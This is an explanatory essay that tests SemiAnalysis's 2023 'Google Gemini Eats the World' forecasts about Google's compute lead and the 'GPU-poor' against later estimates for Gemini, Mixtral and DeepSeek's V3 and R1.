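# SemiAnalysis's "Google Gemini Eats the World" and the GPU-poor prediction

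## The August 2023 post and the argument it started

In late August 2023, SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research and consulting firm, published *Google Gemini Eats The World*, a newsletter post by Dylan Patel and Daniel Nishball (2023). They forecast that Google would soon train AI models with several times the computing power used for GPT-4, the OpenAI model that then led the field. They also forecast that start-ups and researchers with few AI chips would fall behind. They called this group the "GPU-poor", after the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which most developers train their models.

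Patel was the firm's chief analyst. In a November 2023 podcast interview, Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, he said he had worked as a semiconductor consultant since 2017, started the newsletter in 2021 and begun hiring in 2022. The newsletter had about 50,000 subscribers, according to The Inside View's *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*.

GPT-4 was five months old when the post came out. Google's public chatbot, Bard, was plainly weaker, and Google DeepMind had not yet released Gemini, the model it was building to catch up. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that most developers wanted for training language models, was scarce everywhere, and two of the largest cloud companies had effectively run out for anyone who needed hundreds of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that the shortage was delaying his company's plans. *Nvidia H100 GPUs*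 (2023), a widely read market survey from the same month, roughly estimates demand at perhaps 50,000 H100s for OpenAI, 22,000 for the start-up Inflection, 25,000 for Meta (or 100,000, by another account), and about 432,000 across all buyers, worth about $15 billion. It cautions that these guesses could be far too high.

### Compute and scaling

Compute is the computing power that goes into training, studying or running AI models. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and a rule of thumb that Patel quoted to Latent Space gives the total for a language model:

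training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to correct the model. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta had given away that July, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI kept GPT-4's figures secret, but Patel estimated that it was trained for three months on 20,000 A100s, the predecessor of the H100. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second, and real training runs reach perhaps 40 to 60% of a chip's maximum. On those figures, GPT-4's training took 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, around 30 times as much as Llama 2's.

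More compute had tended to produce better models, because a larger model can store more patterns and more text gives it more of them to learn. Patel and Nishball illustrated this with Meena, a chatbot model Google published in early 2020. By their figures, it had 1.7 times the capacity of OpenAI's GPT-2 and 8.5 times the training data. Those numbers multiply to a little over 14, the factor they give for FLOP. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-3, with over 65 times the parameters, over 60 times the tokens and over 4,000 times the FLOP. (Their wording leaves the baseline unclear; the Latent Space hosts took it to be GPT-2.) They called the resulting difference in performance massive. It probably was, but they went on to forecast a much smaller factor, 5, for Google.

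The post's title also comes from Meena. It adapts the title of an internal memo, "MEENA Eats The World", by Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher who had helped invent the transformer, the design behind all these models. Shazeer predicted that language models would work their way into daily life and take up most of the world's deployed computing power. Patel and Nishball wrote that Google's decision-makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it. They concluded that the company had held every advantage and wasted it, but reported that it was now taking language models seriously.

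SemiAnalysis had published another Google memo in May, and its conclusion was the opposite. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, reproduced a leaked document in which a Google researcher told colleagues that open source would outcompete both companies. Open source here mostly meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks hobbyists were adapting it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The researcher listed results such as Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, and Koala, which cost $100. Users in a Berkeley test preferred Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. The researcher concluded that giant models were slowing Google down and that the company should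 publish some small ones and let outsiders build on them. SemiAnalysis confirmed that the document was genuine but noted that it disagreed. In August, Patel and Nishball argued that the same cheap adaptations of Meta's models were a dead end.

### The argument of the post

"Google Gemini Eats the World" starts from the unequal distribution of compute. A handful of firms had 20,000 or more A100 or H100 GPUs, and a single researcher there could get hundreds or thousands of them for a pet project. Patel and Nishball expected OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Elon Musk's X and Meta to have the most compute per researcher. They expected a few of these firms, along with several Chinese companies, to pass 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2024. Compute per researcher mattered to them partly because it attracted talent. Leading researchers in the Bay Area compared GPU counts when choosing an employer,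 and Meta used its coming stock of H100s to recruit.

Patel and Nishball called everyone else GPU-poor. They accused start-ups and open-source researchers of wasting their time on work such as fine-tuning models (training them further on a narrow task) on graphics cards with too little memory. Many were training small models on the outputs of larger ones to climb public leaderboards, which Patel and Nishball thought rewarded style over accuracy. With more than 3.5 million H100s due to reach the market by the end of 2024, they thought little of this work would have commercial value.

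Patel and Nishball counted well-known companies among the GPU-poor: Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models; Databricks, a data company that had just bought the model builder MosaicML for $1.3 billion; and Together, which rents out computing for open models. These firms had world-class researchers and thousands of H100s on order, but that would still not let them train models even one generation behind the frontier (the level of the most capable models at the time). Without such a model, they would have nothing good enough to adapt for business customers. Nvidia, their main chip supplier, also competed with them through its own service, DGX Cloud, which had more GPUs and a longer list of clients. Patel and Nishball admitted they did not know what those clients paid. They gave Databricks the best chance of catching up because it had over 7,000 customers, but only if it spent several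 times more on hardware. They dismissed European start-ups and state-backed supercomputers as "completely uncompetitive". Cohere, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were at least buying chips in bulk, though they were not making their money back.

The post's argument ended with Google as the one company that could escape dependence on Nvidia, because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. The post's free opening does little more than assert that Google's infrastructure is "unbeatably efficient", but SemiAnalysis had given its reasons that spring. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) attributed the advantage more to whole systems than to single chips. Google could connect 4,096 of its TPUv4 chips in one fast network, while Nvidia's closest equivalent connected 256 GPUs. Connecting 4,096 TPUs required 48 of Google's optical switches, compared with about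 568 conventional switches for the same number of Nvidia chips, and the optical switches could route work around a failed machine. Patel, Cozma and Wong were not simply repeating Google's claims, since they called some of those about individual chips disingenuous.

Patel and Nishball charted the advanced chips they expected Google and OpenAI to add each quarter. They made the comparison generous to OpenAI, assuming that its stock of GPUs would quadruple in two years. For Google, they counted only the new full-size TPUv5 and left out older TPUs, the smaller TPUv5e and Google's own GPUs. This gives a sensible lower bound on Google's hardware, but the chart does not show how much of that hardware would go into one model, since Google also needs chips for search, advertising and cloud customers.

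In the post, Patel and Nishball also advised the GPU-poor to move to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token and so need less compute. They recommended speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that fit its own output. They said open projects also needed clean training sets of more than 10 trillion tokens, over five times as many as Llama 2 was trained on, and better ways of testing models than the leaderboards. Without these changes, they wrote, open source could not compete with the commercial giants.

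Two details of the post's wording affect how to test its forecast. The title has Gemini beating GPT-4 "by 5X", but in the text that number describes Google's pace of work, measured against GPT-4's total pre-training FLOP. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. The figure for the end of 2024 also circulates in two versions. An undated repost of the opening, Lifeboat Foundation's *Google Gemini Eats The World*, has "100x". The post on SemiAnalysis's own site has "20x", as does the passage quoted in Business Insider's *The tech world is being dividing into 'GPU rich' and 'GPU poor.'* (2023), which appeared on 28 August US time, so 20x is the figure to test. The post left aside whether Google was willing to release such models without "neutering their creativity" or undermining its own business model.

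Their main claims come down to six:

1. Google would pass five times GPT-4's pre-training FLOP by the end of 2023.
2. It would be on course for 20 times by the end of 2024.
3. Google was the most compute-rich firm in the world.
4. Hugging Face and Together would be left behind, and so would Databricks unless it spent far more.
5. Europe was uncompetitive and would fall further back.
6. Open source could not compete with the large commercial developers unless it changed course.

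### The dispute

Altman replied on X on the Monday the post came out: "Incredible google got that semianalysis guy to publish their internal marketing/recruiting chart lol" (quoted in Business Insider's *AI bros are at war over declarations that Google's upcoming Gemini AI*, 2023). Patel responded with a doctored picture of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, force-feeding Altman milk. In the caption, which Dupré quotes in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*, Patel wrote that the data "is from a supplier of Google" and that "we made the chart."

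That Friday he put the denial in print in *TPUv5e*, a post on Google's smaller new chip. Patel and Kostovic (2023) wrote that SemiAnalysis had no contacts in Google's marketing or hiring departments and took no money from them beyond newsletter subscriptions. The disputed numbers were shipments of the full-size TPUv5, which the firm had estimated from supply-chain information. Altman had questioned the chart's source but offered no figure of his own, so his jibe did little to weaken the claim about chips. Readers still could not check the estimate, because Google closely guarded the actual number. Patel told Latent Space that most people at Google DeepMind did not know it.

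People with less at stake raised a better objection. An X user called Teknium pointed out that the headline made Gemini sound five times better than GPT-4, when the claim was only about compute, and more compute doesn't necessarily make a better model. A Hacker News reader added that the training process and data matter too, and wanted to see Gemini beat GPT-4 on actual tasks first. Both were right about the headline. Improvements from scale had come from multiplying compute many times over, as in the post's own GPT-3 example, and nobody had a formula for predicting how much a fivefold increase would improve test results.

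Some readers found the compute forecast modest. In *AI #27*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) repeated the factors of 5 and 20 and responded "that's it?", because he would have expected at least that much from Google. He reported that traders on the prediction market Manifold gave an 82% chance that Gemini would be released before the end of the year, and similar odds that it would be better than GPT-4. So by the end of that week, there was close to a consensus that Google would have a model somewhat ahead of GPT-4, and people disagreed about how much that would matter and to whom.

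The companies on the poor list had more reason to object. Hugging Face had just raised $235 million at a $4.5 billion valuation, and its chief technology officer called himself "unapologetically GPU-middle-class", as Turing Post's *FOD#17* recorded. Nathan Lambert replied more fully in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*. He worked at Hugging Face and had contributed to the leaderboard, which Patel and Nishball accused of tricking open-source developers into building useless models. Lambert admitted his bias and granted that Patel and Nishball had got many things right, but he defended the leaderboard as a way to find models by unknown developers, who could not easily pay for the testing themselves. Its raw results were public, and users reported models that seemed to have been trained on the test questions.

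His stronger argument was that many AI companies could do well by adapting someone else's general model for their customers, whereas Patel and Nishball had assumed that every AI company should pre-train its own. Meta was already paying for the pre-training. Buying as many GPUs as the leaders might even be riskier, he argued, because the cost kept rising and many companies selling access to their own models could go out of business before their chip contracts, typically two to four years long, ran out. The software writer Matt Rickard went further in *Strategies for the GPU-Poor*. He thought GPU-poor start-ups might be better placed than their GPU-rich rivals within a few quarters, because they could solve real customers' problems while others spent months training, and could switch to whichever model supplier was cheapest. Neither writer disputes that the GPU-rich would build the most advanced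 models. They reject the conclusion that everyone else would fail commercially, though their case depends on Meta or another rich company continuing to give good models away.

### Patel's fuller case

Patel was more careful when he later spoke to the Latent Space hosts than he had been in the post. He said that he had written it in four hours. The research behind it had taken much longer, because SemiAnalysis had traced Google's orders through the companies that assemble and test its machines and through the supply of advanced memory and chip packaging. He also said that a few people who saw a draft had suggested an addition because it would anger the open-source community, and that he had agreed to it. The post's insults therefore deserve less weight than its chip counts.

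He had not changed his mind on those points. He told Latent Space that Google would have more compute than any other company "by like a large, large factor". He thought the GPU-poor misjudged the scale of the market. People at parties boasted to him that they had secured 512 H100s, in a year when Nvidia had sold about 400,000 in one quarter and was selling 530,000 in the next. But he now treated being GPU-poor as relative. OpenAI had far less compute than Google, and every developer would always want a bigger system than it had, so everyone was GPU-poor in some sense.

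Patel said he wanted open source to win, and he listed other work that needed few chips. Much of it involved running models on laptops and phones, which he did not expect Google to do well outside its own products. Memory speed limits this. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has to read 70 gigabytes from memory for every token it produces. At 30 tokens a second, a comfortable reading pace, it would need 2.1 terabytes a second, while a phone manages about 50 gigabytes a second. Speculative decoding helps because it can produce several tokens from one reading of the large model's parameters. Together had released a method of this kind, Medusa, and Patel guessed that developing it had taken a single server with eight GPUs. He also suggested work on new model designs, training across many scattered machines, software that lets models use tools, ways to reach large numbers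 of users, and products that OpenAI would never offer, including pornography.

Patel and his hosts disagreed about fine-tuning. The hosts saw fine-tuning and better data as the best opening for small companies, and cited the French start-up Mistral, which had built a strong small model with relatively little compute. Patel also admired Mistral's model, but he called fine-tuning the existing small models a waste of time unless they were to run on a user's own device. He argued that a larger model in the cloud costs less to run than people think once it serves many requests at once. He said anyone pleased that a tuned small model came close to GPT-3.5 should try tuning GPT-3.5.

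Patel also estimated that matching GPT-4 would take a very good team and about 7,000 H100s running for three months, or fewer with the improvements in methods and data since GPT-4's training. By his estimate, around ten companies had enough chips in one data centre to do it then or would within six months. Together already had 4,424 H100s running, which was short of 7,000 but not hopelessly so. "Open source will match GPT-4", Patel said, which was much more than the August post had led its readers to expect. He doubted that matching GPT-4 would be enough, because by then OpenAI would have moved on to models that handle images and to GPT-5 and GPT-6.

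## The first Gemini models against the forecast, 2023 and 2024

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, less than four weeks before the deadline for the first of Patel and Nishball's compute claims. The models came in three sizes (Ultra, Pro and Nano), and the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, is the one to compare with the forecast. In *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the models, Google's Gemini Team described Ultra's chips and network in some detail but did not disclose the number of chips or the length of the training run, so all figures for Ultra's compute are outside estimates.

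### Five times GPT-4

The most widely used estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. It estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵, or 2.4 times as much. Five times GPT-4 would have been 1.05 × 10²⁶, so by these estimates Ultra used about half the forecast compute.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, describes three ways of estimating training compute. Epoch prefers to count operations, at six per parameter per token, but Google published neither the parameter count nor the token count for Ultra. The second method uses the chips and the training time. Patel estimated GPT-4's compute this way, and so did Epoch, relying on second-hand reports. The third method works backwards from test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows and reads off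 the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Epoch's estimate for Ultra combines the second and third methods, and Epoch labels it "low-precision". Even the guide's best confidence grade covers a range from one third of an estimate to three times it, and three times the Ultra estimate would be well above the forecast.

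Other estimates are higher. A chart in *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts Ultra at about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 times GPT-4, so the forecasters' own later figure is also below the five times they predicted. A forum analyst who reviewed Epoch's calculations settled on 8 × 10²⁵, or 3.8 times. Epoch had used two reported counts of Google's TPUv4 chips, about 57,000 and 77,000. Each chip can do 275 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the smaller fleet would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month and the larger one 2.2 × 10²⁵. Reaching five times GPT-4 would have taken the smaller fleet almost six and a half months and the larger one nearly five, so the estimate depends heavily on the training time, which Google has never published. The analyst also found that Epoch's notes gave a training time of three to six months, while its calculation used one to six. Using the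 range in the notes would raise the hardware estimate from 6 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, very nearly the forecast, although the analyst thought Epoch had assumed too high a share of the chips' top speed.

The method based on test scores may also have pulled Epoch's figure down. It infers low compute from weak scores, so it would underestimate Ultra's compute if Google used its chips inefficiently. Patel and Nishball later concluded that this inefficiency was Ultra's problem.

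The forecast can be read in more than one way. SemiAnalysis wrote that Google was "iterating on a pace" that would pass the mark, and that the model after Gemini had already begun training, so it may have meant Google's total across several models. Adding Epoch's estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google announced in February 2024, brings that total to only 3.1 times GPT-4, or 4.6 times with the forum analyst's figure for Ultra. SemiAnalysis could also have meant the speed at which Google was computing by December, which nobody outside the company can check. But readers took the claim to be about Gemini itself. Marginal Revolution's *AI update* (2023) carried a summary in which Gemini had five times GPT-4's computing power and Google was training it on TPUv5 chips.

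Google trained Ultra on the older TPUv4, but the chart in the August post had counted only the coming TPUv5. The full-size version, TPU v5p, trains large language models 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, according to Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*. The model that most people used to judge the forecast was therefore trained without the chips that the forecast relied on.

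On the ordinary reading, the five-times claim was probably too high by a factor of 1.3 to 2, but the forecast was right that Google would overtake GPT-4 in compute. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) listed GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as the largest models in Epoch's database.

### Twenty times GPT-4

Twenty times GPT-4's compute is 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times Epoch's figure for Ultra, and Google had a year to reach it. That was ambitious even for this field. Rahman and colleagues calculated that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year, but no publicly known model did so that year. The first in Epoch AI's dataset to pass it was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

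Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and rates that estimate as high-precision. So one developer did reach the forecast scale within about two months of the deadline, but it was xAI, using Nvidia's GPUs. In mid-2026, Epoch still listed xAI's next model, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates except where a row names another.

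| Model or forecast | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, SemiAnalysis chart | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, forum analyst | 8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| Forecast for the end of 2023 | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 |
| Forecast for the end of 2024 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 20 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |

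Google might have got there too without disclosing it. Epoch gives no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, the model closest to the deadline, but judges that Google probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Training methods had improved by then, so an estimate based on test scores would have been too high. The forum analyst thought 6 to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP was possible if Google had joined two or three clusters of 100,000 of its sixth-generation TPUs, but could not tell whether it had.

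Patel and Nishball had written only that the path to 20 times was "clear" given what Google was building, which was almost certainly true of the hardware. By their June 2024 figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts and can deliver around 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. That September, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that Google had millions of liquid-cooled TPUs drawing more than a gigawatt in total. A single Google campus already had close to 300 megawatts.

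A company that owns that many chips can't easily use them all to train one model. In the usual method of training, every chip has to finish its share of a step before any can start the next, so one chip running 10% slower makes the whole run 10% slower. Failures are also frequent. Patel and Nishball calculated that a new cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first network failure in about 26 minutes, even if each link lasted five years on average.

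Google was better prepared for this than most. Its engineers had trained Ultra across several data centres, on pods of 4,096 TPUs. They split the model among the chips within a pod, gave each pod a different share of the data, and combined the results over Google's own network. They also kept spare copies of the model's state in memory, so they could resume from an intact copy after a breakdown instead of reloading from disk. According to *Gemini*, the largest training job spent 97% of its time on useful new work, compared with 85% before. This supports what SemiAnalysis had written about Google's systems in the spring of 2023.

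So the lack of a 20-times model probably had more to do with choice. Patel and Nishball pointed out that OpenAI had put most of its extra compute into smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Google seems to have done something similar, since Epoch's compute estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is less than a third of its estimate for Ultra, though the 1.5 Pro estimate comes from test scores alone.

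### How Gemini was received

At the launch, Google reported that Ultra had set records on 30 of 32 benchmarks. It put the most emphasis on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Ultra scored 90.04%, just above the 89.8% that the test's creators had estimated for human experts. Google compared this with a previous best of 86.4%, set by GPT-4.

Those two scores came from different procedures. GPT-4 was given five example questions before answering. Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times, and Google took the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. Otherwise, it used the single answer the model gave without reasoning. GPT-4 scored 87.29% under Ultra's procedure, still behind Ultra, but Ultra scored 83.7% with five examples, behind GPT-4. The two almost tied when each gave its most likely answer, at 84.0% for Ultra and 84.2% for GPT-4. Google published all of these figures,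 but its headline used the pair most favorable to Ultra.

| Test | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 32 reasoned attempts | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| MMLU, five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 53.2% | 52.9% |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Natural2Code (Python, unpublished questions) | 74.9% | 73.9% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 87.8% | 95.3% |
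| MMMU (college questions with images) | 59.4% | 56.8% |

Most of the gaps are too small to mean much. On HellaSwag, the test on which Ultra did worst against GPT-4, Google found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test lifted Ultra to 96.0%, so a small change in training data could matter more than the difference between the two models. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, summarized the results fairly on launch day in *Hot take on Google's Gemini and GPT-4*. He judged that Gemini had matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4 by many measures but had not far surpassed it. He wondered whether Google's failure to do so, with all its resources, meant that language models were nearing a plateau.

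At release, the public could use only the medium-sized Gemini Pro, through Bard, and not Ultra (Bouchard, 2023, *Google DeepMind releases Gemini*). Pro was the Gemini that people knew for the next two months, and independent testers were unimpressed. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) puts it slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU and far below GPT-4 Turbo. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) also found it far behind GPT-4 on text and code, and close to the better open-weight models on mathematics and reasoning. It did beat GPT-4 at translation, where it caught the sense of idioms that GPT-4 translated literally. These results do not measure what Google gained from its extra compute, because Google trained Pro with a fraction of the resources it used for Ultra.

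Google made things worse with a demonstration video, which appeared to show Gemini following a person's hand movements live. Futurum Group's analyst webcast, *Google Gemini AI 1.0 and New TPU*, explained that Gemini could not follow the gestures of rock, paper, scissors one after another. It could recognise the game only if shown all three in one prompt, with a hint that they belonged to a game. Zvi Mowshowitz amended his launch review, *Gemini 1.0*, because he had not at first appreciated "how fake" the video was. Bouchard added a warning within two days and later recorded that Google had unlisted the video.

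Google released Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024 through a paid subscription. The same day, it renamed Bard as Gemini and released an app, Zvi reported in *AI #50* (2024). Two weeks later it suspended the chatbot's generation of images of people, after users posted historically absurd images such as racially diverse German soldiers of the Second World War. The fault had nothing to do with compute, but it did lasting damage to Gemini's reputation. Brown wrote in *Maybe Google Does Win It All*, after the release of Gemini 3, that Gemini had "looked like a disaster" in spring 2024.

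Google's standing among people who compared models closely was already improving. Its updated report on Gemini 1.5 that May rated the new Pro model above Ultra, and the faster, cheaper 1.5 Flash about level with Ultra. In *The Gemini 1.5 Report*, Mowshowitz found that the published metrics supported these ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users talk to two unnamed models and pick the better answer, he noted that 1.5 Pro was midway between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's new GPT-4o, while Flash was somewhat below Ultra. He also thought 1.5 Pro, Opus and GPT-4o were close in quality. So Google had caught up with the leaders, apparently with a model that took less compute to train than Ultra.

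### SemiAnalysis's view in 2024

SemiAnalysis came to much the same judgement. In May, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that many firms were within "spitting distance" of OpenAI's latest version of GPT-4. They repeated a rumour that a coming Gemini 2 Ultra would beat GPT-4 Turbo in every way, though Google released no such model that year. They still thought Google would win the race if compute and capital decided it.

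In June 2024, SemiAnalysis accepted that AI capabilities had generally stagnated since GPT-4. The only reason it gave was that no developer had managed a massive increase in the compute used for a single model. It said that every model released so far was roughly at GPT-4's level because its training compute was too. This is hard to reconcile with its August 2023 forecast, which implied that Google would be well beyond that level by the end of 2023. SemiAnalysis added a second reason for Gemini Ultra and for large models from Nvidia and Meta, which had used at least as much compute as GPT-4 but with an "inferior architecture".

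Ultra's results fit both explanations. It performed about as well as GPT-4 with perhaps two to four times the compute, an increase too small to show much about what a 20-fold increase would have done. The success of Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests that better methods mattered at least as much as compute.

By September, Patel and his co-authors were putting more weight on methods. They wrote that Google's models lagged behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's even though Google had more compute. They blamed model architecture again, along with synthetic data (training text that other models write) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. They expected Gemini 2 to change this. They were less sure that Google would keep its lead in hardware, because OpenAI and Microsoft had more aggressive long-term data centre plans.

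## What developers with less compute achieved, 2023 to 2026

The first good evidence against the forecast came from Europe, which Patel and Nishball had called uncompetitive. In December 2023, less than four months after their post, the French start-up Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains that such models split some of their layers into blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral had eight experts in each of these layers and used two per token. In Mistral's own tests, it matched or beat GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks, which put it about one generation behind GPT-4. The post had said that Hugging Face and Together would not be able to train even a model that good.

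The larger Mixtral 8x22B followed in April 2024. It scores 121 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and OpenAI's June 2023 update scores 122. Epoch estimates that training the model took 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of GPT-4's training compute, but labels that estimate speculative.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

A Chinese company then did much better with only slightly more compute. DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer had spun off in May 2023, released its open-weight model V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and its training text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count in the usual rule:

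6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training DeepSeek's V3 took roughly a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the same training would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the GPT-4 estimate. V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, and DeepSeek rated it comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though weaker than both on factual questions in English. V3 also scored close to GPT-4o on Epoch's index, with 133 against 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

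DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. A month after releasing V3, it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives R1's training costs. The published costs for both models assume a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
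| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero (first reasoning version) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The GPU-hours reported for V3 are believable, because they imply that each chip averaged about 340 trillion operations a second during pre-training, half the rate SemiAnalysis assumed for H100s in its 2024 cluster calculation. But the $5.6 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and the experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it includes the cost of the chips only as an assumed rental price.

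Most of the saving came from the experts. Each expert layer has 256 experts, and the router picks eight per token. If the router keeps picking the same few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowered the bias for experts that had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few.

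DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which is in theory twice as fast as using 16-bit ones. To limit rounding errors, it scaled the numbers in small blocks and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, this method changed the training loss (the error in predicting text) by less than 0.25%.

The H800's weakness is its slow connections to other chips. With V3's experts spread over many machines, the GPUs would have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek scheduled the two to happen at the same time, and sent each token to no more than four machines. It also invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory the model needs for a long conversation. This matters more for the cost of running V3 than for the cost of training it.

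The 2023 post recommended that open projects adopt mixture-of-experts models, training sets of more than 10 trillion tokens and speculative decoding. DeepSeek's V3, the most famous counterexample to the post, matched this advice almost exactly. It is a mixture-of-experts model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek also trained it to predict an extra token ahead, which supports speculative decoding. Patel now gives this kind of engineering even more credit. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that the biggest gains come from designing models and hardware together, and cites how DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's chips.

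R1's training was cheap for a different reason. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program compared them with the known result or, for code, ran tests. Each answer's score was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made higher-scoring answers more likely. R1-Zero learned this way without human-written solutions, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added example answers and further rounds of training to make R1.

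DeepSeek then fine-tuned six small Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, which made them much better at reasoning. In 2023 Patel and Nishball had mocked people for training small models on the outputs of larger ones. The method worked well when the larger model was good at reasoning.

### Was DeepSeek GPU-poor?

R1 shook stock markets, and many people concluded that AI would need far fewer chips (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025, *DeepSeek Debrief*). SemiAnalysis objected immediately. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared the $6 million figure to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They believed that High-Flyer, which had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021 before the US restricted exports, now shared access with DeepSeek to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that DeepSeek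 had spent well over $500 million on GPUs and about $1.6 billion on servers in total.

These are outside estimates, and High-Flyer also used the chips for trading. But if they are even roughly right, DeepSeek was not GPU-poor by the post's threshold of 20,000 A100s or H100s. SemiAnalysis expected several Chinese firms to pass 100,000 by the end of 2024.

Patel and colleagues also argued that V3 was less surprising than it looked. They cited estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. Over the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, that is an 11-fold drop, so a sixth of GPT-4's compute should have been enough to beat it. They added that Google had released its reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking a month before R1, and that it was cheaper to use and beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported.

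They also wrote that DeepSeek had left R1's compute out of its paper because the number would show how many GPUs it had. That suspicion now looks weaker, because the figure DeepSeek later published was only about 5% of V3's, although it again excludes preparatory work, such as experiments with a smaller model on A100s.

DeepSeek is good evidence that a strong model does not need an enormous training run, but weak evidence that a GPU-poor lab can keep up. Together, one of the firms on SemiAnalysis's GPU-poor list, already had more than twice as many chips in 2023 as DeepSeek used to train V3. The firms on that list lacked the research DeepSeek used to decide which run to do, and SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepSeek had more than twenty times as many GPUs as that run needed.

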